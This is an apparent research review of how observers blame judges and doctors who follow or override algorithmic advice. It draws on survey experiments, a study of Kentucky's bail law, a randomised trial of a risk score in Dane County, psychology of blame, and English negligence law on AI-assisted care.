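Contrary to the prediction about cover, readers blamed the judge who followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation more than the judge who had no advice, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed the judge who rejected its advice to imprison the defendant more than the judge who had no advice, by about 6%. In the terms used for doctors, on a 100-point scale, the override penalty was 6 points, the cover was −9 and the blame asymmetry was −3. Readers were slightly harder on the judge who followed the algorithm than on the one who overrode it, but the difference was not statistically significant.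 This is the pattern labelled "more blame either way" in the invented table of mock jurors, but the effects here are much smaller.

Readers blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Surden's argument assumes that a judge can shift some of the blame to the score, but these readers did not treat blame as a fixed amount to divide.

The probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Across all six versions with advice, blame rose by 5.3% to 9% of the scale, with no significant differences by source. Ozer and colleagues advise treating these small increases as close to nothing. The version readers saw also made no difference to how likely they were to vote for the judge, and a lost vote matters more to an elected judge than a slightly worse rating.

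The second study, in March 2022, kept only three versions: no advice, an algorithm the judge followed, and an algorithm she overrode. Of 3,656 participants, 1,423 passed the attention check. Blame was again slightly higher in both algorithm versions than with no advice, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The second study found some evidence that the near-zero average hid opposite reactions among readers. Readers also rated how far they distrusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most blamed her about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Only the minority of readers with the highest trust blamed her more than a judge who had no algorithm. The less trusting readers seem to have thought it reasonable to reject an algorithm's advice. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting readers blamed her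 about 17% less than the least trusting, though this trend was not statistically significant.

Some readers also thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had handed over a decision that was hers to make. Ozer and colleagues asked whose judgement the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Readers of the version in which the judge agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that she should have relied more on herself, and people who said so blamed her more. One reader commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing, but the extra blame is very small and uncertain, and the part they attribute to this view is under 2% of the blame scale. The estimate also assumes that nothing else drives both the view and the blame, and Ozer and colleagues warn that it is not very robust.

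An experiment like this can miss effects. The second study discarded three in five participants, and people who read survey questions carefully may judge differently from people who glance at a headline. Ozer and colleagues also note that the version without advice was worded somewhat differently from the others, which might have raised blame in all the versions with advice. This could hide a real reduction in blame from having advice, but it would matter less when comparing judges who followed the advice with judges who overrode it.

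A larger gap is that the judge's mistake was always a release that led to a pedestrian's death. No reader saw a case in which the judge jailed a man the algorithm would have freed. Ozer and colleagues left that case out because no one can observe what a jailed man would have done if released. They cite evidence that the public weighs needless detention and wrongful release differently, so their result may not extend to judges who override a lenient recommendation. The evidence from Kentucky includes such overrides.

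### Kentucky's cut-off at 14 points

In 2011 Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist. A new offence while another case was pending added 7 points, a prior felony conviction added 1, and having no verified local address for the past year added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. A court employee telephoned the judge, described the defendant and the alleged crime, and could mention the risk level but not the exact score. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

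A state law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had chosen no money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, so its advice was far more lenient than judges' earlier decisions.

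Albright compared about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points after the law, from 31%, an increase of about 50%. There was no similar change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, which makes it less likely that judges had become more lenient towards everyone.

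To better isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright looked at the border between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are barely different, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation of leniency. The rate of lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points higher just below the border than just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants with 13 points and "high" for those with 14, and those with 14 more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

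Another correction was needed because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had already been consulting it, Albright used the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, from which she infers that judges had consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions near the border. This later estimate replaces the 50% given for these borderline cases in her March 2024 draft and in McKay's article.

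### Why Albright reads the change as cover

Albright describes two ways a recommendation could affect judges' decisions. If it only gives them information, it should have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges there already knew the risk levels, which automatically determined the recommendation. If it changes the consequences judges face for a mistake, lenient decisions should become more common wherever it applies.

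In her model a judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × cost to the judge of that misconduct > chance that bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct and that the judge would lose 10 units of reputation for a visible mistake. Money bail would keep him in jail half the time, at a loss to her of 4 units when it did. Her expected loss is 3 units if she releases him and 2 if she sets bail, so she sets bail. Now suppose a recommendation of leniency reduces her loss from a mistake to 6 units, because she can say that the legislature advised it. Her expected loss from releasing him falls to 1.8, so she releases him even though her opinion of him has not changed.

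Two results support the view that the label influenced judges beyond the information it gave them. Lenient decisions increased across the whole range of scores, from 0 to 13, and also among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that those defendants were low risk, yet the share who got lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

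### What else could have moved the judges

The Kentucky data record what judges decided but not what they feared. Albright's model assumes that the only harm judges face is to their reputations, so any change in behaviour caused by a recommendation that adds no information will look like an effect of reduced blame. Judges could have other reasons to follow the recommendation.

The most obvious alternative explanation is respect for the legislature. After the law passed, judges knew how much risk elected lawmakers considered acceptable, which they had previously had to decide for themselves. A conscientious judge might release more people because she considered it her job to apply that policy, even if nobody would have criticised her for doing otherwise. Albright's account of information covers only information about the defendant, so it does not rule this out.

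Judges may also have followed the recommendation partly because it was easier. To depart from it, a judge had to give a reason, though a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright treats this requirement as trivial, and it is for a single case, but these judges decided by telephone in a few minutes, and a tired judge may drift towards the option that needs no reason.

The law also made many other changes. It was about 150 pages long, and one provision told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences, but she had less than three months of cases from before the law to compare with the two years after it. She also had no record of what court employees told judges on the telephone, so she could not tell whether they had begun to present low-risk defendants more favourably.

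Albright's wording has become more cautious. She attributes the results to "reputational cover" in her March 2024 draft, to reduced liability in the April 2025 version, and more broadly to a change in the cost of certain decisions in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website. Her design best supports the last of these. Reputational cover is plausible, but of the three it is the one that conflicts with Ozer and colleagues, whose readers did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm.

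Even if cover is the right explanation, Kentucky is not a test of the override penalty. The law's only recommendation was leniency, so a judge who overrode it set money bail, and nobody could show that she had been wrong. In Surden's scenario the judge overrides a warning, but Kentucky's legislature made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

Protection from blame also cannot fully explain when judges followed the advice. In slides from an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, even though the legislature's advice protected judges equally in both cases. Judges may have expected a worse reaction if a Black defendant reoffended, or they may have judged Black defendants more harshly themselves.

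### How often judges override

Judges often release defendants against a tool's advice, which they would rarely do if fear of blame strongly governed them. The best evidence comes from Dane County, where researchers ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of a modern risk score in court. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compare the decisions in the trial's interim data with the advice.

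| Advice and decision | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) | Judge did not see it (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond advised, signature bond given | 543 | 510 |
| Signature bond advised, cash bail set | 70 | 89 |
| Cash bail advised, cash bail set | 173 | 149 |
| Cash bail advised, signature bond given | 162 | 195 |
| Decisions that differed from the advice | 24.5% | 30.1% |

Only the middle column contains overrides, because a judge cannot override advice she has not seen. The right-hand column shows how often judges' own views differed from the tool's when they had not seen its advice. Seeing the advice reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points. Judges who saw it agreed with it about 75% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review gives this figure as 70%, but that matches the cases in which judges did not see the advice.

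The bottom row is the most relevant to Surden's prediction. When the tool advised cash bail and the judge saw that advice, she released the defendant on a signature in 162 of 335 cases (48%), compared with 57% when she did not see it. These releases would look bad in a newspaper if the defendant offended. Seeing the advice therefore changed some decisions in the way we would expect if the judge feared blame, but she still took that risk on the record nearly half the time.

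One would also expect a drop of 8 or 9 points if the judge simply found the score informative, and the trial's design cannot separate the two explanations. According to the summary of the trial's final report, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the score whenever the judge did. A prosecutor could then cite a high score in the hearing, which would make ignoring it more awkward and also give the judge a stronger argument for bail.

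Griffin and colleagues found that the judges responded cautiously to the score. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the score, compared with 58% when she did not. Nearly all of the difference went into cash bail of $500 or less. Setting a small bail is an easy way for a judge to put on record that she heeded a warning, but she would also choose it if the score had made her only a little more worried.

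Evidence from other places also suggests that judges feel free to disagree. An American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia (2018) reports that tools recommending less incarceration had little effect on how many people judges locked up, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright found that release without money bail in Kentucky rose 15 points from 31%, but judges still set money bail for roughly half of the defendants the law favored releasing without it. Her figures cover only the first bail decision, and some defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway, so the rise is compatible with little change in incarceration.

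Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available research shows no sign of over-reliance, and cite a study of Virginia in which the effect of the recommendations weakened over time. One would expect the effect to strengthen if judges were steadily learning that overrides are dangerous. They also stress that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States, and that little is known about what leads a judge to override.

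### What judges say

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges used risk scores selectively, to manage competing pressures from their institutions. Esthappan argues that a score can lend legitimacy to a difficult decision, but that the tools contain so much measurement error that using them can also erode a judge's legitimacy.

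Judges would then choose case by case whether to use the score as cover. A judge who wants to release a defendant can mention his low score, and one who distrusts a high score can talk about the tool's errors. The risk to legitimacy also resembles the complaint by some readers in Ozer and colleagues' experiment that a judge should decide for herself. But interviews may miss the fear of blame, because a judge who set bail to avoid bad press has little reason to tell a sociologist so and may not have admitted it to herself.

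Some judges never look at the risk score, so they are unlikely to feel pressure to follow it. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied Pennsylvania judges who sentenced defendants without using a new tool for predicting reoffending. Pruss attributes this to local habits concerning pre-sentence reports, changes that the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of resistance, and poor communication with judges, rather than to the usual explanations that judges distrust such tools or feel threatened by automation.

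### Fear of blame without much blame

Ozer and colleagues measured what the public thinks of a judge after a disaster, and Albright measured what judges do beforehand, but neither asked judges how much blame they expect. Judges act on that expectation whether or not it is accurate.

Some evidence suggests that bail judges react to the threat of public anger. Albright cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges made harsher decisions after police arrested a local defendant for a violent crime, even though the arrest was unrelated to the cases before them. The arrest may have reminded judges of how the news covers a bad release, but it could also have made them overestimate the danger of releasing defendants.

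A judge may be right to fear more blame than the average reader would give her. An election opponent, a reporter or a victim's family can do her a great deal of harm even if most voters don't care, and a high score in the file makes it easy for any of them to accuse her. The readers who trusted experts most did blame the judge more for an override. If such people are more common among editors, officials and senior judges than in the general population, a judge would face more blame at work than one would expect from a national survey.

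She may also expect to be attacked more often than she would be. Survey readers see a single case that ended in tragedy, while a judge hears about the few releases that became scandals and seldom about the many defendants who went home, came back to court and made no news. But professionals do sometimes predict laypeople's views correctly, as the medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's study did when they guessed that the public would be more lenient towards a doctor who followed an aid. An experiment that asked judges to predict the ratings of Ozer and colleagues' readers could show whether judges are as accurate.

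## Why is an override blamed more in some cases and not in others?

People probably blame doctors more than judges for a wrong override because they see the two kinds of advice differently. They treat a flag on a brain scan as a finding that the radiologist ignored, and a risk score as an opinion on a question that the judge is there to answer. No experiment has compared blame for doctors and judges under the same conditions, so this is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways. The explanation is also incomplete, because the medical studies disagree about how much of the asymmetry comes from extra blame for overriding the algorithm and how much from the protection of agreeing with it. Psychologists have several explanations, most of which account for one of those two parts much better than the other.

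### Imagining the better outcome

Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue in *Norm Theory* that people judge an event by comparing it afterwards with the alternatives that come to mind. A bad event upsets them more when they can easily imagine a better outcome, which is easiest when something unusual led to the harm.

In one experiment, people read that Mr Jones died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. They then finished his family's sentence, "If only...". In one version Jones had left work at his usual time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had taken his usual route but left early. More than 80% of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed the unusual one back to normal. Miller and McFarland found a similar effect on compensation. People recommended over $100,000 more for a man shot in a shop he had visited only because his regular shop was closed than for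 a man shot in his regular shop.

Observers can more easily imagine a better outcome when someone has rejected a recommendation that would have led to it. A juror can picture a radiologist accepting the software's flag on a bleed more easily than he can picture her noticing the bleed unaided, when he has no hint of what would have drawn her attention to it. Norm theory therefore predicts that people will blame her more for overriding the software than for missing the bleed unaided, as Bernstein's mock jurors did.

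If people blame an override more because the advice makes a better outcome easier to imagine, they should penalize judges too, unless that outcome is just as easy to imagine without the advice. That may be true in the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, in which a judge chose between probation and prison for a drunk driver. Readers can picture prison without an algorithm's help. Nobody has measured what those readers imagined, so this remains a guess.

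A larger difficulty is that norm theory is mainly about how the person who made the choice feels, and other people's blame can follow the opposite pattern. Kahneman and Miller told 138 people about two drivers who each picked up a hitchhiker and were robbed. One almost never gave lifts and the other often did. While 88% expected the first driver to feel more regret, 77% expected others to criticise the second more severely. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated three of the classic comparisons between exceptional and routine behaviour with 684 people and again found more regret after an exception. The effect on regret is therefore fairly secure, but this is little evidence about blame. If the hitchhiker result carries over, a radiologist who hardly ever disagrees with the software would regret a wrong override more than one who disagrees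 every week, but colleagues would blame the second radiologist more.

Norm theory may explain the strength of jurors' anger better than their decisions about fault. The compensation study was about how much a victim should receive, and in the filmed malpractice trial by Arkes and colleagues, defying the aid was associated with harsher punishment but did not change the verdict.

Kahneman and Miller also report that people expect more regret after an action than after a failure to act. Of 138 respondents, 92% thought that an investor who lost out on $1,200 by switching shares would feel worse than one who lost out on the same amount by staying put. In the experiments on overriding, though, the override was often not the more active choice. The radiologist who overrode the AI reported a clear scan, and the British family doctor who overrode the program ordered no test. If people do blame overrides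 more because they see them as actions, it must be because they treat the aid's advice as the default, so that declining it counts as doing something.

### Sharing the blame

Another explanation is that an adviser may take on some of the responsibility when a professional follows the advice, so she is blamed less for an error than if she had made it alone. If she overrides the advice, the decision is wholly her own, as if she had no aid. Compared with having no aid, following advice should therefore reduce blame for an error, and overriding it should not increase blame. Pezzo and Pezzo found this pattern.

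People behave as if taking advice lets them share responsibility for a decision. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer trained people to different levels on a task in which some judgements mattered more than others, then stopped giving feedback and offered advice instead. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer read as sharing responsibility when a mistake would be costly. The participants may also have wanted to be right when it mattered, and the experiment did not test whether others would have blamed them less for taking advice.

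In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how other people respond, using students in Zurich and real money. Each group of four divided 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split of 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the other two, or delegate the choice to the second player. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In a separate version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. The table shows the average punishment after an unfair split.

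| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| First player delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Die version: first player chose it | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die version: first player delegated, die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by about 70%, and nearly all of that punishment shifted to the person who made the choice. Delegating to the die cut it by about a third, and much of that punishment disappeared because a die can't be punished. The players seem to have understood this, since the share of first players who delegated rose from 17% without punishment to 56% with it.

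A decision aid falls between the second player and the die. Like the die, it can't be fined, but it may be more skilled than the person using it, which is a good reason to rely on it. There are two reasons to expect an aid to shift less blame than delegating did for the first player. A professional who consults an aid still makes the final decision, whereas the first player gave it away. And the first player gained from the unfair split, while a doctor who follows bad advice has usually made an honest mistake.

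Involving someone else can also increase blame. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott trace this to the spokespersons' style of delivery, which has no obvious counterpart in a risk score. Still, their result makes it easier to understand how Ozer and colleagues' readers could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. People don't always treat blame as a roughly fixed sum, as Bartling and Fischbacher's players did when they could move it from one person to another.

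### How good people think the aid is

Responsibility sharing doesn't explain the largest medical effect, because Bernstein's jurors penalised radiologists for overriding the AI but gave them little protection for agreeing with it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein suggests that hype leads people to see AI as almost magical, which may explain the effect better. If jurors think the AI is almost infallible, a radiologist who contradicts it would look reckless rather than unlucky. Telling jurors how often the AI errs should then reduce the penalty, and it did, removing it for the bleed and shrinking it for the cancer.

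By the disclosed error rate, half of the system's flags were false alarms, so a flag still meant an even chance that the patient was bleeding into his brain. A careful radiologist would not ignore odds like that, and a juror who thought the figure through might have judged her more harshly. Jurors instead became more lenient, which suggests they had first assumed that a flag was almost certainly right.

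But a belief that the AI is almost infallible should also excuse a radiologist who follows it. Bernstein's jurors gave the radiologist little credit for agreeing with the AI until they learned its error rate. The outcome of the case may be the reason. Jurors who hear about a wrong acceptance learn that the AI missed a bleed, while those who hear about a wrong override learn that it caught one. Jurors may therefore keep their faith in the AI only when that faith counts against the radiologist. This would be an outcome bias about the AI rather than the doctor, and an experimenter could check for it by asking jurors how accurate they think the AI is.

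Accuracy figures can also raise people's opinion of an aid. Nurek and Kostopoulou did not tell their British participants how accurate the doctor's program was, and they quote a warning from Pezzo, Nash and colleagues that leaving this out may bias a study against aids. Bernstein's results point the other way. Both could be right, because a figure would lower people's opinion of a tool they had thought nearly perfect and raise their opinion of one they had thought mediocre.

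Ozer and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the judge's algorithm, so for judges the best evidence on this point is indirect. The readers who trusted experts most judged an override most harshly. Trust in experts differs from trust in a formula, but the result is what one would expect if blame depends on how seriously the observer takes the advice. It also suggests that the average reader took a diagnostic AI more seriously than a sentencing algorithm.

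### Care and skill

Following advice can look careful, but it can also suggest that the person couldn't manage alone. Several studies found that people think less of doctors who use a decision aid at all.

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments, and in all of them the doctor who used no aid got the highest rating for diagnostic ability. In two of them, students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or deep-vein blood clot and read about a doctor who used no aid, an unspecified aid or one developed at a prestigious medical centre. In another, 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room judged the same three kinds of doctor. Using the prestigious centre's aid did not remove the difference. In the last, 131 senior medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied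 it by treating the patient either less or more aggressively than it recommended. The doctor who showed independence by defying the aid was still rated below the one who used none.

Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, took this negative view as established and ran three more vignette studies to explain it. They also tried to explain why evaluations of such doctors vary so much. That variation is a reason not to assume that every doctor loses the same standing with every patient.

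Nurek and Kostopoulou's British participants, by contrast, preferred the doctor who followed the program and were more likely to recommend him to a family member. Before learning the outcome, about 60% said that doctors should use such programs frequently or always, and 6% said they should never use them.

When the recommended test was non-invasive, the gap in satisfaction between the doctor who followed the program and the one who didn't was wider among participants who were more worried by their symptoms. On the study's regression estimates, the doctor who followed the program was about 8 points ahead on the 100-point satisfaction scale among participants who were not at all worried, and about 29 points ahead among those who were very worried. Satisfaction with him hardly changed with worry, so the gap grew because worried participants were less satisfied with the doctor who didn't follow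 the program. Nurek and Kostopoulou suspect that participants took that doctor's refusal to order the test as a lack of thoroughness. They did not ask participants about this, but a worried patient would have reason to care about thoroughness.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Nurek and Kostopoulou point out that the aided and unaided doctors in the 2007 study reached the same diagnosis, so the unaided doctor had shown more skill. They asked about satisfaction and whether people would recommend the doctor, which probably reflected how thorough and safe the doctor seemed. Checking a program may therefore make a doctor seem more careful, even if it also makes them seem less skilled.

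Neither study is about harm. The British patient was unharmed even when the doctor skipped the test and the disease was serious, because it was quickly diagnosed another way. After an injury, the question in malpractice law is whether the doctor was careful, not brilliant. The same habit can therefore lower a doctor's standing when nothing has gone wrong and protect him in court, and Pezzo and Pezzo's students judged him in both ways.

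A judge gets much less credit for checking. Some of Ozer and colleagues' readers complained that a judge should decide for herself. This complaint doesn't seem to be mainly about machines, since a probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. People want a kind of independence from a judge that they don't want from a family doctor. This explains well why following advice didn't protect the judge from blame. It would also explain why overriding advice brought her no extra blame, but only if readers thought that a judge who rejects advice is doing her job even when the result is terrible. The experiments don't show whether they thought so.

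### Ordinary practice

An override can take a professional towards what most colleagues would do or away from it. Kahneman and Miller's work on exceptions suggests that an override away from common practice should look worse, because people most easily imagine a better outcome by replacing an unusual action with the usual one. Malpractice law favours customary treatment, which also suggests that such an override would be blamed more.

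In the chemotherapy experiments, participants judged an override less harshly when it meant using the standard dose. German physicians hardly objected to such an override, but Americans in 2020 still penalized it.

What counts as ordinary can also change as an aid spreads. While few hospitals use it, a radiologist who goes by her own reading is doing what most radiologists do. Disagreeing with the aid becomes unusual once every hospital uses it and most readings agree with it. In both chemotherapy experiments the hospital already used the AI routinely, so the experiments cannot show whether blame for an override grows as an aid spreads. The smaller American gap in 2023 is some evidence against steady growth, but too many other things had changed to settle the question.

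Judges have no standard choice comparable to the 900 mg dose. Their decisions vary a great deal, and so does how closely they follow a risk tool, so readers have no obvious routine to compare an override with. Readers may also have thought probation too lenient for a repeat drunk driver whatever the algorithm recommended. In that case they would have blamed the judge in every version, and the advice could have made little difference.

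### Doctors and judges side by side

Besides the profession, the stories in these experiments differ in whether the algorithm detected a fact or estimated a risk. The bleed was already on the scan when the radiologist signed her report, but the drunk driver had not yet killed anyone when the judge ruled, so the algorithm that advised prison was at best right about a risk. Readers may forgive someone more readily for misjudging a risk than for overlooking something in front of her. The chemotherapy case is closer to the judge's, because nobody can know in advance how a patient will respond to a dose. The American gap in that case was still very large in 2020 and moderate in 2023, so this distinction cannot be the whole explanation.

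The judge's error also harmed someone through another person's crime, whereas a radiologist's error harms her patient directly. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the person who made the last choice received most of the punishment. If blame works similarly outside the laboratory, most of it goes to the driver, and an algorithm has less room to affect the judge's smaller share.

The experimenters also asked different questions. In the medical studies with the clearest effects, participants said whether the doctor had met her duty of care or whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. An accurate flag is relevant to both questions because it shows what a careful doctor had reason to know. Ozer and colleagues asked how much blame the judge deserved, which does not prompt a comparison with what a reasonable judge would do. A better test would keep the harm and the question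 the same and change only the profession.

The table lists conditions that raise or lower blame for a wrong override. "Tested" means an experiment varied the condition or compared observers who differed in it, and "conjecture" means the link is inferred from other findings.

| Condition | Blame for a wrong override | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Observers know how often the aid errs | Lower | Tested on mock jurors; clearer for the bleed than for the cancer |
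| The professional reads the case before seeing the aid's advice and again afterwards | Lower | Tested on mock jurors with one brain-bleed case |
| The override leads away from ordinary practice | Higher | Tested in the chemotherapy experiments; the size varies by country and year |
| The observer has high trust in experts | Higher | Tested on readers judging a judge |
| The patient is worried | Higher | Tested by Nurek and Kostopoulou, but on satisfaction rather than blame |
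| The aid detected something already present, rather than predicting an event | Higher | Conjecture |
| The better choice is hard to imagine without the aid's advice | Higher | Conjecture from Kahneman and Miller |
| The professional overrides the aid often | Higher | Conjecture from the hitchhiker case |
| Most colleagues now follow the aid | Higher | Conjecture |
| Another person's wrongdoing comes between the decision and the harm | Lower | Conjecture from Bartling and Fischbacher |
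| People expect the professional to decide for herself | Lower | Conjecture; Ozer and colleagues linked this expectation to blame for following, not for overriding |

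## What do law and employers demand of a person who departs from an adopted system?

Under English negligence law, a doctor must act as a responsible doctor would, whether she follows a decision aid or overrides it. Employers that have adopted a system may also treat its advice as the starting point and expect anyone who departs from it to record the decision or give a reason. A professional with a clear right to disagree can therefore still face more work and a greater risk of blame for doing so.

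### The standard of care after a rejected recommendation

English courts judge a doctor's care mainly by two decisions, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of practitioners in her field would accept what she did as proper. *Bolitho* lets a judge set that body's opinion aside if it does not withstand logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a statement on how English private law applies to harm from AI. A commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that *Bolam* still applies.

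If a radiologist reported a scan as clear although the software had flagged a bleed, other radiologists would tell the court whether a responsible colleague, with the same scan and the same flag, could have done so. They would answer much the same question if the software had missed the bleed and she had agreed with it. The legal test itself does not treat overriding the software as more blameworthy than following it. She is not negligent merely because she overrode software that was right, and she is not automatically excused if she followed software that was wrong.

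The evidence can still make a wrong override harder to defend than a wrong acceptance. If a radiologist wrongly overrides the software, the patient's lawyer can point to the flag it recorded. If the radiologist wrongly accepts the software's result, the defence can argue that the software missed the bleed too, which is some evidence that it was hard to see. English judges decide these cases without juries and give reasons, so they may be less influenced by this than the American mock jurors were, but none of the experiments tested judges in malpractice cases.

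American malpractice law also favours customary treatment, so Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), whose chemotherapy example Tobia and colleagues borrowed, expected it to protect a doctor who rejects an unusual dose. If they are right, a doctor gains no legal protection by following a machine's unusual advice, however good it is, and has a reason to use the machine only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Tobia's participants were slightly more lenient towards the doctor who accepted the unusual dose, but they were asked only what a reasonable physician could have done, whereas Price, Gerke and Cohen were describing legal doctrine.

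Custom changes, however, and a tool can become part of it. A clinician quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* argues that AI now detects breast cancer so much better than the best human readers that a doctor has to ask, "How can I not be using AI?" Breast screening has the strongest evidence for such a change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse with AI. A radiologist who dismisses a flag from a system with that record has more to explain than one who dismisses an untested product. Under *Bolitho*, a group of specialists who routinely ignored such a system might struggle to defend the practice as logical.

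That would be a reasonable development as long as courts kept considering the individual patient. The danger is that courts will presume a tool with a good average record was right in the case at hand, and doctors will follow it to protect themselves even when they can see it has failed.

Other fields offer much less support for treating the tool as the standard. The same review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access presumably left many of its correct suggestions unused, but under the present standard that would not count as careless, because a responsible doctor did not have to consult a chatbot.

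### Why the clinician is the easiest person to sue

The experiments measured what observers think of a doctor, but a patient's lawyer first has to choose whom to sue. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that the lawyer will usually choose the clinician and her employer. They suggest that a clinician who formally makes the final decision draws liability away from everyone who designed, sold and installed the system, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine.

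Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a driver using a car's self-driving mode, who must agree to take over at once when the car requires it. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The driver had no realistic chance to prevent the crash, but would probably be liable for it in a country with fault-based liability, such as the UK. The clinician has more time than the driver but may know just as little about why the system acted as it did. Lawton and colleagues imagine a doctor using a diabetes program that is less accurate for patients of some ethnic backgrounds, without knowing what data its developers trained it on.

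The developer is harder to sue successfully. A patient who sues over a defective product must identify and prove the defect, which requires expensive experts when the system is opaque. The relevant English statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Even where the Act applies, the defect must have existed when the product was supplied, so an error introduced by a later update would not count. The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available at the time. A clinician who loses may try to recover part of the damages from the developer, but she faces the same obstacles, and the supplier's contract may rule out her claim.

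Claimants could sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training on the system, but Lawton and colleagues think a claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Her employer can pay the damages, because vicarious liability makes employers liable for employees' negligence in the course of their work.

This argument is stronger on who is at fault than on who pays. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service (NHS) in England, confirms that its schemes cover care involving AI, even where staff used an AI tool their employer had not approved. However, the schemes do not pay for the criminal defence of someone charged with gross negligence after wilfully departing from procedure. Clyde & Co adds that NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, owe patients a non-delegable duty when they use AI, meaning that a trust remains responsible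 even if it hands part of the care to someone else. An NHS radiologist is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself.

Vicarious liability requires a finding that the employee was at fault, and she may still suffer from that finding. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians, sometimes called "second victims", who develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after an incident. They also suspect that incidents with AI will be harder to live with, because a doctor who cannot tell why the system erred can learn little from the error.

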